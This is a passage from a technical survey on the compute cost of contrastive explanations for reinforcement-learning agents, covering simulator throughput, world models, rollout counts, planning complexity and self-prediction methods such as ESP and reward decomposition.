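EnvPool runs the original Atari emulator on many processor threads. *OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) reports that its speed levelled off at about 25,000 steps per second on a workstation with a 20-core Intel i7. On two AMD server processors with 128 cores in total, Delfosse and colleagues measured maximum speeds of 280,000 steps per second for EnvPool and 360,000 for ALE-VectorEnv, a similar tool.

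Octax runs its games on a graphics processor (GPU). It includes 21 games for CHIP-8, a virtual machine from the 1970s with a black-and-white display of 64 × 32 pixels. On an RTX 3090, it reached 350,000 steps per second running 8,192 copies of Pong. Radji and colleagues calculate that this is 14 times as fast as EnvPool on the same workstation, but EnvPool was running the more complex Atari version of Pong.

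Two Atari projects from 2026 have almost the same name. Jaxtari, from a June paper by Maier and colleagues, is an emulator that runs the original game code. JAXtari, from an October paper by Delfosse and colleagues, is a collection of rewritten games.

Jaxtari is *differentiable*, which means a researcher can calculate how a small change in the joystick input or memory would affect the screen. Its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference emulator on all 64 games that Maier and colleagues tested, but the tests covered only 30 frames per game for memory and 60 for the screen.

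It ran 30,200 steps per second with one copy of Pong on an Apple M1 Max, and 677,299 with 256 copies on a GTX 1080 Ti. The appendix defines a step as a single processor instruction, so neither figure is as competitive with EnvPool as it looks. The Atari's processor runs roughly 20,000 cycles per frame at about four cycles per instruction, so a frame takes about 5,000 instructions. The M1 Max result is therefore about six frames per second, and the GPU result about 135 frames per second across all 256 copies. The original console displays 60 frames per second for a single game.

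JAXtari is far faster because it doesn't imitate the console's hardware. All 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues benchmarked ran at a million or more steps per second on an A100 GPU. Pong and Freeway exceeded 100 million when the program supplied lists of objects instead of images. The paper defines throughput as steps per second in one place and frames per second in another, and a step normally covers four frames, so the absolute figures could be off by a factor of four.

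| Simulator | Games | Hardware | Parallel copies | Throughput per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvPool | Original Atari | 20-core Intel i7 | Best of several sizes | About 25,000 steps |
| EnvPool | Original Atari | Two AMD EPYC 7742 | Best of several sizes | Up to 280,000 steps |
| Octax | 21 CHIP-8 games | RTX 3090 | 8,192 | 350,000 steps |
| Jaxtari (June) | Original Atari | Apple M1 Max | 1 | 30,200 instructions |
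| Jaxtari (June) | Original Atari | GTX 1080 Ti | 256 | 677,299 instructions |
| Jaxtari (June) | Original Atari | GTX 1080 Ti | 4,096 | 2.95 million instructions |
| JAXtari (October) | 15 of more than 45 rewritten games | A100 | Varies by game | At least 1 million steps |

JAXtari gives up some fidelity for speed. To check the rewritten games, Delfosse and colleagues had one language model extract the rules from manuals and another compare them with the code. People then played the original and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, for example, reversing the direction of an ice floe normally removes a block from the player's igloo, but the code made an exception for a finished igloo. The extracted rules didn't mention this exception, and a person confirmed it by playing the original.

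Standard agents learn at similar rates in JAXtari and the original games, and reach scores of the same order of magnitude. But small differences in timing and collisions remain, and Delfosse and colleagues don't expect a policy trained in one version to work directly in the other. JAXtari is therefore a good choice for explaining an agent trained in it, but an agent trained on the original games may behave differently there than it would in those games.

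Branching is especially easy in JAXtari because the complete state, including the random-number key, is an ordinary value. The program can start two runs by passing the same state to the step function twice, with different actions. If a game uses the key in the same way at every step, both runs also draw the same random numbers at each step.

High throughput is most useful when a comparison needs many pairs of runs. With only one copy, Jaxtari ran 2,458 instructions per second on the GTX 1080 Ti, less than a tenth of its speed on the M1 Max. An explanation based on a single pair may therefore be faster to produce on an ordinary processor, although the total time also depends on how fast the policies choose their actions.

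### Learned transition models

When no simulator exists, the agent and the foil both have to be run in a learned transition model. The model predicts the first step from the real state and each later step from its own previous prediction, so errors can accumulate over longer runs.

Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the environment multiplies existing errors by at most L per step. The total error e then follows

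eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + δ

Starting from zero, the error after n steps is at most

eₙ ≤ δ · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is 1, the bound is nδ. Maier and colleagues derive this formula for an approximate version of their emulator, but the same reasoning applies to a learned model. With δ = 0.01 and L = 1, the error is at most 0.06 after six steps and 0.78 after 78. With L = 1.1, the bounds are 0.08 and 169. A small change in how much the environment amplifies errors therefore matters far more over a long horizon than over a short one.

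This is a worst case, and errors in games often appear suddenly instead of growing smoothly. In Space Invaders, Maier and colleagues slightly blurred the emulator's memory readings. With one setting, the first error appeared in the first frame. With a setting about 0.3% lower, it appeared only after 2,364 frames, or around 40 seconds. A learned model that looks perfect for several seconds could fail just as suddenly when a ball just touches the edge of a paddle.

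A foil policy's outcomes are harder for a model to predict because the foil is designed to do what the agent doesn't. Suppose the foil moves right six times in a row, while the agent moves right only 1% of the time. If the agent's moves are independent, a million six-move sequences from similar states in the model's training data would contain an expected 0.000001 sequences of six right moves. With enough random exploration to raise the share of right moves to 10%, the expected number is one. The model may still predict the outcome well if moving right has the same effect everywhere, but it won't have learned about a trap that the agent never came near.

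Researchers who train agents on fixed datasets face a similar problem. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the learned policies often diverge from the behaviour that produced the data. They also describe a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve. Doctors may treat a patient aggressively when they suspect, for reasons missing from the records, that the patient is severely ill. The treatment is then correlated with bad outcomes even if it helps. A transition model trained on those records would wrongly predict harm from a foil policy that used the treatment more often.

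This second problem doesn't arise if the records contain everything that influenced the choice of action. An artificial agent's own records usually do, because its developers can store all its inputs. Recordings of human drivers used to train a driving model are much less likely to include everything that influenced the drivers.

Despite these difficulties, learned models are good enough to train strong agents. In *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), Alonso, Jelley and colleagues trained Atari agents entirely inside a learned model, using about two hours of real play per game. Across 26 games, the agents averaged 1.46 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues applied one method with fixed settings to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and continuous control.

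These results measure how well the agents perform, and an agent can learn from a model that is wrong about many details. Both methods also keep collecting real data with the latest policy, which corrects the model wherever that policy goes. But a foil policy never acts in the real environment, so the model's errors along the foil's route go uncorrected.

### Counterfactual world models

The question "why didn't you jump just then?" is about an event that has already happened. An ordinary model predicts a new future from scratch, without using the record of what happened next. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead start from that record and predict how it would have differed if the agent had taken another action. They call their model a *counterfactual world model*. It keeps the random events that occurred, so it doesn't have to predict where the next obstacle would have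 appeared.

Such a model can learn from pairs of simulated runs that share their random draws. Real environments don't supply such pairs, so the researchers also developed a version based on a diffusion model, which generates an image from random noise. For each recorded step, the program runs the diffusion model backwards to find the noise that produces the observed next frame, then runs it forwards from the same noise with a different action.

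The researchers tested this version on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur stands, jumps or ducks to avoid cacti and birds. They compared the images from both kinds of model, then used the models to train agents. The agent results are averages over 15 training runs:

| Measure | Counterfactual model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Error when the action stays the same | 0.37 | 1.89 |
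| Unwanted change to the obstacles | 2.34 | 9.57 |
| Distance from realistic images (FID) | 15.94 | 37.72 |
| Obstacles hit by the trained agent | 3.77% | 7.89% |
| Average survival time | 109.0 | 97.5 |

Agents trained with true counterfactuals from the game hit 3.29% of obstacles and survived for 113.9 on average, so the learned model came close to the real simulator. The learned model's advantage over the ordinary model is less certain. The collision rate of agents trained with the ordinary model had a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points, which suggests that a few failed training runs account for much of the difference.

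Chrome Dino also suits the method unusually well because the obstacles don't react to the dinosaur, whereas drivers in traffic respond to what a car does. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues distinguish between luck that affects all actions equally and luck whose effect depends on the action. With four runs per group, they prove that sharing reduces noise in training if the standard deviation of the first kind is at least 3.8 times that of the second. Sharing can still help below this threshold, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

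The coverage problem also remains. The researchers derive an upper limit on the average error in the predicted return of an alternative run. If some situations are up to 100 times as likely under the foil policy as in the training data, the limit is ten times as high, and bringing it back down would take 100 times as much data. If the foil policy reaches situations that never occur in the training data, there is no limit.

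The method is attractive for explanations because it needs only a record of the agent's run. A car's log could supply the real traffic, and the model would have to simulate only the foil. However, the log becomes less informative as the foil moves away from the car's actual route. The experiments also did not test whether the models produce correct explanations, only whether they help train agents.

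Explaining a single event raises a further problem, because an agent's data may not show whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and each choice leads to a crash half the time. Ice might cover either both roads or neither, so an agent that crashed on the left would also have crashed on the right. Or ice might always cover exactly one road, so turning right would have prevented the crash. If the agent can try only one road at a time, its data look the same in both cases.

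Kim, Abbasov and colleagues prove that their training method is unbiased whatever the model assumes about how random events affect different routes, because training depends on averages. But the answer to "would I have crashed anyway?" depends entirely on that assumption. A simulator has the same limitation when its developers had to guess these effects. An explanation can avoid the problem by comparing crash rates over many runs instead of stating what would have happened in that particular case.

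## What the second policy costs

Comparing crash rates means running both policies many times. If each policy gets N rollouts with a horizon of H steps, one explanation costs

B + N · H · (e + p₁ + d) + N · H · (e + p₂ + d)

B is the compute needed to build the foil policy. The other letters are the compute needed per step: e to advance the simulator, p₁ and p₂ to choose the agent's and the foil's next action, and d to describe the result in concepts.

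When both policies take equally long to choose an action, adding the foil doubles the computation needed for simulation. In the 2018 method, the computation slightly more than doubles because the foil policy needs both Q_t and Q_I for every decision, while the agent needs only Q_t. A foil written as a few lines of code decides faster than a neural network, so simulating it may take less computation than simulating the agent. A developer can also reuse the agent's rollouts for other questions about the same state, so ten foils take 11 sets of rollouts instead of 20.

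B varies much more. It is zero for some foils, while others take as much computation as training the agent did.

### How many rollouts

Suppose a user wants to know how likely a crash is within 50 steps under each policy. Every rollout gives a yes or a no. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the share of crashes in N independent rollouts misses the true probability by ε or more:

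P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, N must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, which rounds up to 738. Simulating two policies with a horizon of 50 then takes 73,800 steps, or fewer if crashes end some runs early.

The user probably cares most about the difference between the two probabilities, which is harder to estimate than either one. If one estimate is 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low, the difference is off by 0.1. Applying the inequality to the difference itself gives 1,476 independent rollouts per policy. Sharing random draws between the policies can reduce the number needed, but the bound doesn't account for this, so a developer would have to measure the variance instead.

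Halving the permitted error from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the number of rollouts per policy from 738 to 2,952, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% raises it only to 1,060. Testing more concepts requires few extra rollouts, because the same set can be used for all of them. For ten concepts under both policies, 1,337 rollouts per policy are enough to keep all 20 estimates within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence.

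These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible probability. If the true probability is near 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives 139 rollouts instead of 738.

Rare events need more rollouts. An event that happens in 1% of rollouts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 of them, and one that happens in 0.1% needs 2,995 for the same chance. Seeing an event once doesn't show how common it is. Estimating a 1% risk to within half a percentage point takes about 1,522 rollouts by the normal approximation.

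The main version of the 2018 method avoids this by following only the most likely path, which takes 100 steps for both policies at this horizon. But it needs a transition model that gives the probability of each possible next state. Many simulators only draw a next state at random, so finding the most likely one would take many draws at every step.

### From steps to seconds

An Atari agent normally holds each action for four frames, so 73,800 decisions cover 295,200 frames. Radji and colleagues cite speeds of up to a million frames per second for EnvPool on high-end hardware, and 40 to 190 million frames per hour for CuLE, which runs the Atari emulator on a GPU. With the speeds from the previous section, the simulation would take:

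| Simulator | Speed | Time for 73,800 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EnvPool, high-end hardware | 1 million frames per second | 0.3 seconds |
| EnvPool, 20-core workstation | 25,000 steps per second | 3 seconds |
| CuLE, fastest | 190 million frames per hour | 5.6 seconds |
| CuLE, slowest | 40 million frames per hour | 27 seconds |
| Jaxtari (June), GPU, 256 copies | About 135 frames per second | 36 minutes |
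| Jaxtari (June), M1 Max, one copy | About 6 frames per second | 13.6 hours |

Maier and colleagues count processor instructions as steps, and the Jaxtari rows account for this. Treating each instruction as a game step would give 2.4 seconds on the M1 Max and 0.11 seconds on the GPU.

None of these times includes choosing the actions, which can take longer than running the game. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) compares several versions of a fast Pong game on one RTX 5090 graphics card. The C version ran 60 million steps per second with random actions, but only 4.5 million when a network with 2 million parameters chose them. More than 90% of the time was spent running the network and passing data to and from it. A Rust version was twice as fast as the C version with random actions, but no faster with the network. The JAX version reached 140 million steps per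 second with the network. JAX can run the game and the policy together on the GPU, which avoids transferring data between them at every step.

A JAX program has to compile before it runs, which took between 3 and 45 seconds in those experiments. That hardly matters in a long training run, but for a single explanation, compiling could take longer than the simulation. A system that answers many questions would compile the program once and keep it running.

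Translation can be the slowest part. Simple rules over the simulator's own variables take almost no time. But if a vision-language model labelled every state at one second per image, 73,800 images would take 20.5 hours. Labelling one state in every 50, as Wen and colleagues did for their robot, would take about 25 minutes but could miss short events.

### What building the foil adds

Forcing a single action, as Amitai and colleagues do in COViz, makes B zero. The 2018 method also needs no training when λ_f is 0, because Q_I then covers only the current step and a program can calculate it whenever the foil policy reaches a new state.

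In TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, a foil takes three calls to a language model if the first program runs: one to interpret the question, one to write the code and one to explain the result. Every repair adds a call to the debugger and another to the coder, plus one to the evaluator if the new program runs. (In the algorithm as printed, a program that runs at the first attempt never reaches the evaluator. Adding that check would cost one more call and seems worth it.)

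Training a separate policy has by far the widest range of step counts. The smallest case in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* is Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright. Lowering the average return from −853.5 to about −1,000 took 1.3 rounds of updates on average, or about 130 episodes of 200 steps. That is 26,000 steps, roughly a third of the 73,800 in the example above. The largest CartPole case took 33 to 50 million steps, 450 to 670 times as many as the example. Researchers commonly train an Atari agent for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, so training a foil from scratch could take about as many steps as that CartPole case.

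| Foil | Needed before any question | Cost of building each foil |
|---|---|---|
| One forced action | Nothing extra | None |
| Bonus for the current step only | Translation function | None |
| Full Q_I | Translation function | A training run for each starting state; length unknown |
| Code from a language model | A description of the system | Three calls, plus two or three per repair |
| Separately trained policy | Nothing extra | 26,000 to 50 million steps in published tests |

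All five also need a simulator or a learned transition model. The first two rows show that a second policy doesn't have to require much computation.

Reusing a foil reduces the computation per answer. A policy that walks more upright, or a program for an on-off controller, works from any starting state, so a developer can use it for many questions. If a foil takes 50 million steps to train and is used for 1,000 questions, that is 50,000 training steps per answer, fewer than the simulation needs. A developer can't spread the computation for Q_I in this way because Q_I depends on the starting state.

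### Whether a large state space costs more

The number of states hardly affects the cost of the simulation itself, although van der Waa and colleagues worried about the cost of simulating several policies "in large state spaces". Hoeffding's inequality doesn't include the number of states, so 738 rollouts are as good for an Atari game with up to 10³⁰⁸ states as for a grid with 10,000. Similarly, a poll of a large country doesn't need a larger sample than a poll of a small one. A bigger state takes longer to store and process, but this cost grows far more slowly than the number of states.

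The total computation depends on the horizon, the variance of the results and the computation each step requires. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of steps in each run. It may also increase the variance, because random events have more time to make the runs diverge.

Finding a good policy is much harder than following one. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) shows how an agent with a simulator can find a near-optimal action for its current state. The algorithm tries each of k actions C times and repeats this from every resulting state, down to depth H. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and keeping the best action at each state. A foil policy could plan this way without training in advance, using a reward that includes the user's bonus.

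The running time is O((kC)^H), which doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon H. With four actions (k = 4) and three samples of each (C = 3), the deepest level of the tree has about 3 million states at a horizon of 6 and 9 × 10⁵³ at a horizon of 50.

Three samples are also far too few for the theorem's guarantee. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a permitted loss of 1 when the highest possible value is 10, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁹⁷ simulator calls in total. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at the deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root but still leaves more than 10⁴⁴⁸ calls.

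No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every state offers two actions and a single randomly chosen end state holds the reward. At depth 50 there are about 10¹⁵ end states, and testing them all at a million per second would take 36 years.

But the policy "always take the first action" needs only 50 steps to get through the same tree. The exponential computation comes from searching for a good policy, so a question that fully specifies the foil takes far less computation to answer than one that leaves most of the choices open. "Why didn't you keep going right?" specifies almost every choice, while "Why didn't you play more cautiously?" requires a search unless someone first turns "cautiously" into a rule.

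A middle option is to look for a near-best strategy within a restricted class. Kearns and colleagues do this in related work summarized in the same paper, again without any dependence on the number of states. Foils often form such a class. The user may say "go right for a while, then up" without saying where to turn, which leaves ten possible policies on a ten-by-ten grid. Simulating each one 1,199 times would estimate all ten crash probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At a horizon of 50, that takes about 600,000 steps, which is practical on any of the faster simulators.

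#### Where the number of states comes back

In the grid, many branches of the search tree lead to the same state, and a planner can merge them. Kearns and colleagues note that the merged tree is never wider than the number of reachable states. With 10,000 states and a horizon of 50, it has at most 500,000 entries instead of 9 × 10⁵³. Branches in an Atari game are much less likely to reach the same state, since a small difference in one object's position makes a different state. Planning a foil in the 2018 grid therefore takes little compute largely because the grid is small, and this part of van der Waa and colleagues' worry is justified.

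The alternative is to calculate a policy for every state at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the best possible number of samples for this as proportional to

|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression equals 40 million. It is no longer exponential in the horizon, but it grows in direct proportion to the number of states, which rules it out for Atari. Neural networks get around this by treating similar states alike. That is why 50 million decisions can be enough to learn a game with 10³⁰⁸ possible memory contents, though without the guarantee.

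In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) try to avoid both kinds of growth. Their planner draws one shared set of future states for each time step, rather than new states for every action, and weights each state by how likely each candidate action is to lead there. With 1,000 shared states per step, ten actions per state and a horizon of 50, it would draw 50,000 states and calculate 500 million weights, which GPUs can do quickly. In simulations of continuous control, the planner did substantially better than tree-based planners on long horizons.

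The proof that the method's computational cost grows only polynomially with the horizon assumes overlap, meaning that the shared states are plausible results of the actions being compared. If turning left and turning right lead to entirely different streets, few of the states are useful for both. The version with the proof also requires the probability of each transition, which many simulators don't provide.

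The number of states matters again when the developer has to train a transition model or a concept classifier, because a larger space leaves more gaps in the training data. It also matters if the developer wants to prepare answers in advance. At 73,800 steps per state, covering the whole grid would take 738 million steps, or about 44 minutes at 280,000 steps per second, but an Atari game has too many states to cover this way.

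### Measured times

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published running time for a foil policy in Atari or continuous control. The closest evidence is from the COUNTERPOL experiments, which included a two-legged robot and ran on a single A100 GPU, but their results are in numbers of updates, not hours.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* does report running times for a related kind of explanation. It presents EARL, a Python library with four methods that look for a state in which the agent would have acted differently. The test agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system. It observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. At each step it chooses a source station, a destination station and how many bikes to move, up to ten, which gives 250 possible actions.

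One of the methods, GANterfactual-RL, trains a generative model in advance. The other three are versions of RACCER, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) first tested on two small grids. They search the states that the agent could reach, looking for a short sequence of actions that the agent might plausibly take and that reliably leads to a different decision. The original version searches a tree for 300 iterations. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind use an evolutionary algorithm with 24 generations of 100 candidates, and Rewind starts from a past state instead of the present one.

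| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Explanations needed before GANterfactual-RL takes less total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 seconds | 0.00073 seconds | – |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 34.82 seconds | 1,436 |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 70.66 seconds | 708 |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191.2 seconds | 262 |

The last column shows the break-even point, which is the preparation time divided by the time that GANterfactual-RL saves on each explanation. For the 100 states in the experiment, even the tree search took only about 5.3 hours, far less than the preparation alone. The paper's text gives the preparation time as around 16 hours, but the 50,000 seconds used here is 13.9 hours. If 16 hours is right, the three break-even points rise to 1,655, 816 and 302.

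The break-even points also hold only if the agent stays the same. GANterfactual-RL learns which states lead the agent to which actions, so a developer who retrains the agent would probably have to repeat the preparation. Its explanations were also worse, since 82% of the states it generated obeyed the rules of the bike-sharing system, such as the limit on bikes per station, compared with 100% for the three searches.

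The tree search might need to run far longer to give reliable results. In the original grid experiments, Gajcin and Dusparic used only 10 simulations to estimate how reliably a sequence led to the new decision. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10 simulations ensure an error below 0.43 with 95% confidence, which is almost no guarantee for a probability. Ensuring an error below 0.05 with the same confidence would take 738 simulations, nearly 74 times as many.

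These times are only a rough guide to foil policies. RACCER tests many candidate sequences for each answer, whereas a foil comparison follows two policies, which should take less time. But RACCER has no second policy to train. The EARL experiments also don't report how many simulator steps each search used, so the times can't be converted into estimates for a foil comparison. The experiments do show that an explanation can take minutes in a system with just five stations. EARL's developers also had to write a function that returns the bike simulator to an arbitrary state, because the simulator couldn't do this already. Any foil comparison would need the same one-time work.

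### Memory and delay

Memory is rarely the main obstacle. Saving all 73,800 states as Atari screens, at one byte per pixel, would take about 2.5 gigabytes. A program that immediately translates each state into 17 yes-or-no concepts, and saves only those, needs less than 160 kilobytes. Running many copies of the simulator at once takes more memory, but still not much. The most demanding simulator with published figures in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* used about 28 gigabytes for 65,000 copies. At that rate, the 1,476 rollouts in the example would take about 0.6 gigabytes.

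Explanations produced after a run don't delay the agent. If a user asks while the agent is acting, the program can copy the current state to another processor, which delays the agent only for the time the copying takes. Sharing the agent's processor is a problem for fast systems. The driving agent in D'BEAST makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, so a 35-second explanation would take as long as about 174 decisions. The water-tank agent in TalkToAgent has 20 seconds between decisions, enough for many short simulations.

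Running rollouts in parallel can shorten the user's wait. They don't depend on each other, so with enough processors all 1,476 can finish in about the time one takes. Delfosse and colleagues note that the standard Atari emulator runs environments one after another, which removes this speedup. More processors don't help with a longer horizon, because each step in a rollout depends on the one before it.

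A program can also show an early estimate and improve it as more rollouts finish. After 50 rollouts per policy, each estimated crash probability is within about 0.19 of the true value with 95% confidence. That is enough to tell a route that nearly always ends in a crash from one that hardly ever does. But stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing invalidates the 95% guarantee, which applies only when the number of rollouts is fixed in advance.

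## Explanations that avoid running a foil policy

A developer can avoid simulating a second policy by training the agent to predict whatever an explanation will need. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) proposes a method of this kind. It objects that the 2018 method simulates policies when a question is asked, which "can be expensive or impossible", and that the resulting explanation has no formal link to the calculation behind the agent's choice.

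Expense is now less of an objection, since a fast simulator can run both policies thousands of times in seconds. The objection that running them is impossible still holds for a robot or a car without a good simulator. Even a fast simulator doesn't supply the missing link between the outcomes and the agent's reasons, as in the earlier example of an agent that avoids a corridor because of its dark floor, not its traps.

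### Making decisions from predictions

An action value predicts future reward. A general value function (GVF) predicts how much of some other feature f will accumulate:

Q_f(s, a) = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

As with an action value, the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Suppose f is 1 whenever the agent is next to a trap and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the GVF is the expected number of steps the agent spends next to a trap. An agent can learn a GVF in the same way as an action value, with the feature in place of the reward.

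In the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model of Lin and colleagues, every decision goes through such predictions. One network predicts all the GVFs for an action, written Q_F(s, a). A second network, the combining function C, turns them into an action value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest value. This design is a concept bottleneck like LICORICE's, except that the concepts describe the agent's future instead of its present state.

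The definition is circular, because the GVFs predict what will happen under the agent's own policy, and that policy depends on the GVFs. Lin and colleagues deal with this by adapting DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network. Their version, ESP-DQN, makes two updates for each batch of recorded steps:

- It moves the GVF predictions towards F + γQ_F(s′, a′), where F is the list of features observed at that step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the best action there.
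- It moves the output of the combining function towards r + βQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward and β its discount factor. The GVF network stays fixed during this update.

Both targets come from an older copy of the networks, so they don't shift with every update. For a version that uses tables instead of networks, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best one and that the GVFs come as close to their true values as desired. The proof requires long enough intervals between refreshes of the older copy, and features informative enough that any two state-action pairs with the same predictions have the same value. The neural version, like DQN, has no such guarantee.

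### From predictions to an explanation

Suppose that, for each action, the grid agent predicts its chance g of reaching the goal, the number of steps n it will take, and the number of steps t it will spend next to a trap. Suppose also that the learned combining function is 100g − n − 2t².

| Action | Chance of reaching the goal | Steps | Steps next to a trap | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
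| Up | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 83 |
| Right | 0.90 | 6 | 4 | 52 |
| Difference | +0.05 | +4 | −3 | +31 |

The agent goes up, and the explanation has to divide the 31 points among the three predictions. The better chance of reaching the goal contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, and the four extra steps contribute −4. The traps' contribution is harder to assign because t is squared, so the value falls at a rate of 16 points per step when t is 4 but 4 points per step when t is 1.

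*Integrated gradients*, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs, averages this rate along a straight line from one set of predictions to the other. Here the average is −10 points per step, so three fewer steps next to a trap contribute 30 points. The contributions total 5 − 4 + 30 = 31, which equals the difference in value. A real combining function has no such simple formula, so Lin and colleagues estimate the average from 30 positions along the line, which still takes far less computation than thousands of rollouts.

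With many features, a full list of contributions would be too long to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. In the example, the traps' 30 points alone outweigh the −4. The goal's 5 points would too, but when several sets qualify, the method picks the one with the largest contributions. The user would learn that the agent goes up because it expects to spend less time next to traps.

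Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if the contributions add up to the difference in action values. Soundness ties the explanation to the agent's choice but doesn't guarantee that the agent's predictions are true. If the agent wrongly predicted a trap on the right, its explanation would be just as sound.

The foil is also limited to a single action, as in COViz, so the predictions for Right don't show what would happen if the agent kept going right until it reached a wall.

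### Lunar Lander, CartPole and Tug of War

Lin and colleagues tested ESP in three environments, using features they picked by hand. Some features describe how an episode ends, such as whether the spacecraft lands safely. Others track variables that the simulator or the reward function already uses. For a continuous variable such as speed, the feature can be its change at each step, so the GVF predicts how much the variable will change in future. Lin and colleagues argue that the benefit of hand-picked features will often outweigh the work of providing them.

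In one Lunar Lander example, the spacecraft is falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fires the main engine. The minimal explanation for preferring the main engine to the left engine contains only the landing features, which makes sense because the left engine would speed up the rotation. The minimal explanation for preferring the main engine to doing nothing contains only velocity.

Tug of War is a two-player game that the researchers built in StarCraft II. Each player has a base in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings for it, which then produce soldiers that march towards the enemy. The first player to destroy a base wins, and if no base falls within 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses. The agent may have thousands of possible purchases in a round, and its only reward is for winning.

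One version of the agent predicted 17 features. Twelve were the damage that each of three unit types would do to each of the four bases, four showed which base would be destroyed or end up weakest, and one showed whether the game would last all 40 rounds. Another version predicted 131, including the damage that each unit type would do to every other type.

The researchers trained every agent 10 times. In Lunar Lander and CartPole, the ESP agents performed statistically indistinguishably from ordinary DQN agents and needed about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and was more stable than the 131-feature version or the DQN agents. With a 17-number bottleneck, a network of the same shape that didn't learn the GVFs consistently failed. Forcing decisions through a few numbers can therefore make learning much harder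 unless the agent is also trained on what each number should represent.

These results are good evidence that self-prediction needn't hurt performance, though Tug of War is much easier than full StarCraft II. The agent makes at most 40 decisions per game and receives a prepared list of numbers instead of a screen. It also trained against a single opponent, and its win rate was measured against that same opponent.

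#### Two flaws in the agents

In CartPole, the explanations revealed a weakness in the agent near the left edge of the track. When the cart was close to the right edge, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation correctly pointed to the edge. The researchers then reversed the state, putting the cart close to the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation now pointed to the angle of the pole. The agent hadn't learned how important the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

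In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, a large enemy force was attacking the agent's bottom base. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend itself, but bought only one building there and lost. According to the explanation, the agent predicted that it would do a lot of damage in the top lane later and was saving its minerals for that. It also predicted that more buildings at the bottom would protect the base, but gave this too little weight. The researchers think the agent made this mistake because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

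A simulation against the same opponent would instead have shown the bottom base falling. GVFs show what the agent expects, which a developer needs to know to understand why it made a mistake. A rollout in an accurate simulator shows what happens next, which a user needs to know to decide which option is better. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to check the GVFs' accuracy, and the error was small by the end of training. However, they measured it in states that the agent's own policy reached, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are elsewhere.

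### Splitting the reward by type

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced as an explanation method in 2019, is a simpler version of the same idea. The designer divides the reward into types, such as the penalty for moving and the reward for reaching the goal. The agent learns a separate action value for each type and chooses actions by the sum of these values. Lin and colleagues describe this as a special case of ESP in which the features are parts of the reward and the combining function is linear and already known.

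To compare two actions, *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts one list of values from the other:

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

In the first section's example, stepping towards the goal was worth 79.1 and stepping away 62.2, a difference of about 16.9. The goal accounts for 15.4 of this and the penalty for moving accounts for 1.5. The goal's share may puzzle a user, since the agent reaches the goal and collects 100 points either way. The goal is worth less on the longer route only because the agent gets there later, and splitting the reward by type doesn't show the delay.

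Saulières lists several works that combine reward decomposition with other explanations, including one that adds Hayes and Shah's descriptions of the agent's policy. All of them need an agent that learns a separate value for each part of the reward. A developer can't recover these values from an existing agent that learned only their total.

### Splitting the reward by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the action value into the rewards the agent expects at each future time step. In the grid example, stepping towards the goal gives [−1, −0.9, 81], and stepping away gives [−1, −0.9, −0.81, −0.73, 65.6]. The lists make it easy to see that stepping away delays the large reward by two steps, but they don't show what the rewards are for.

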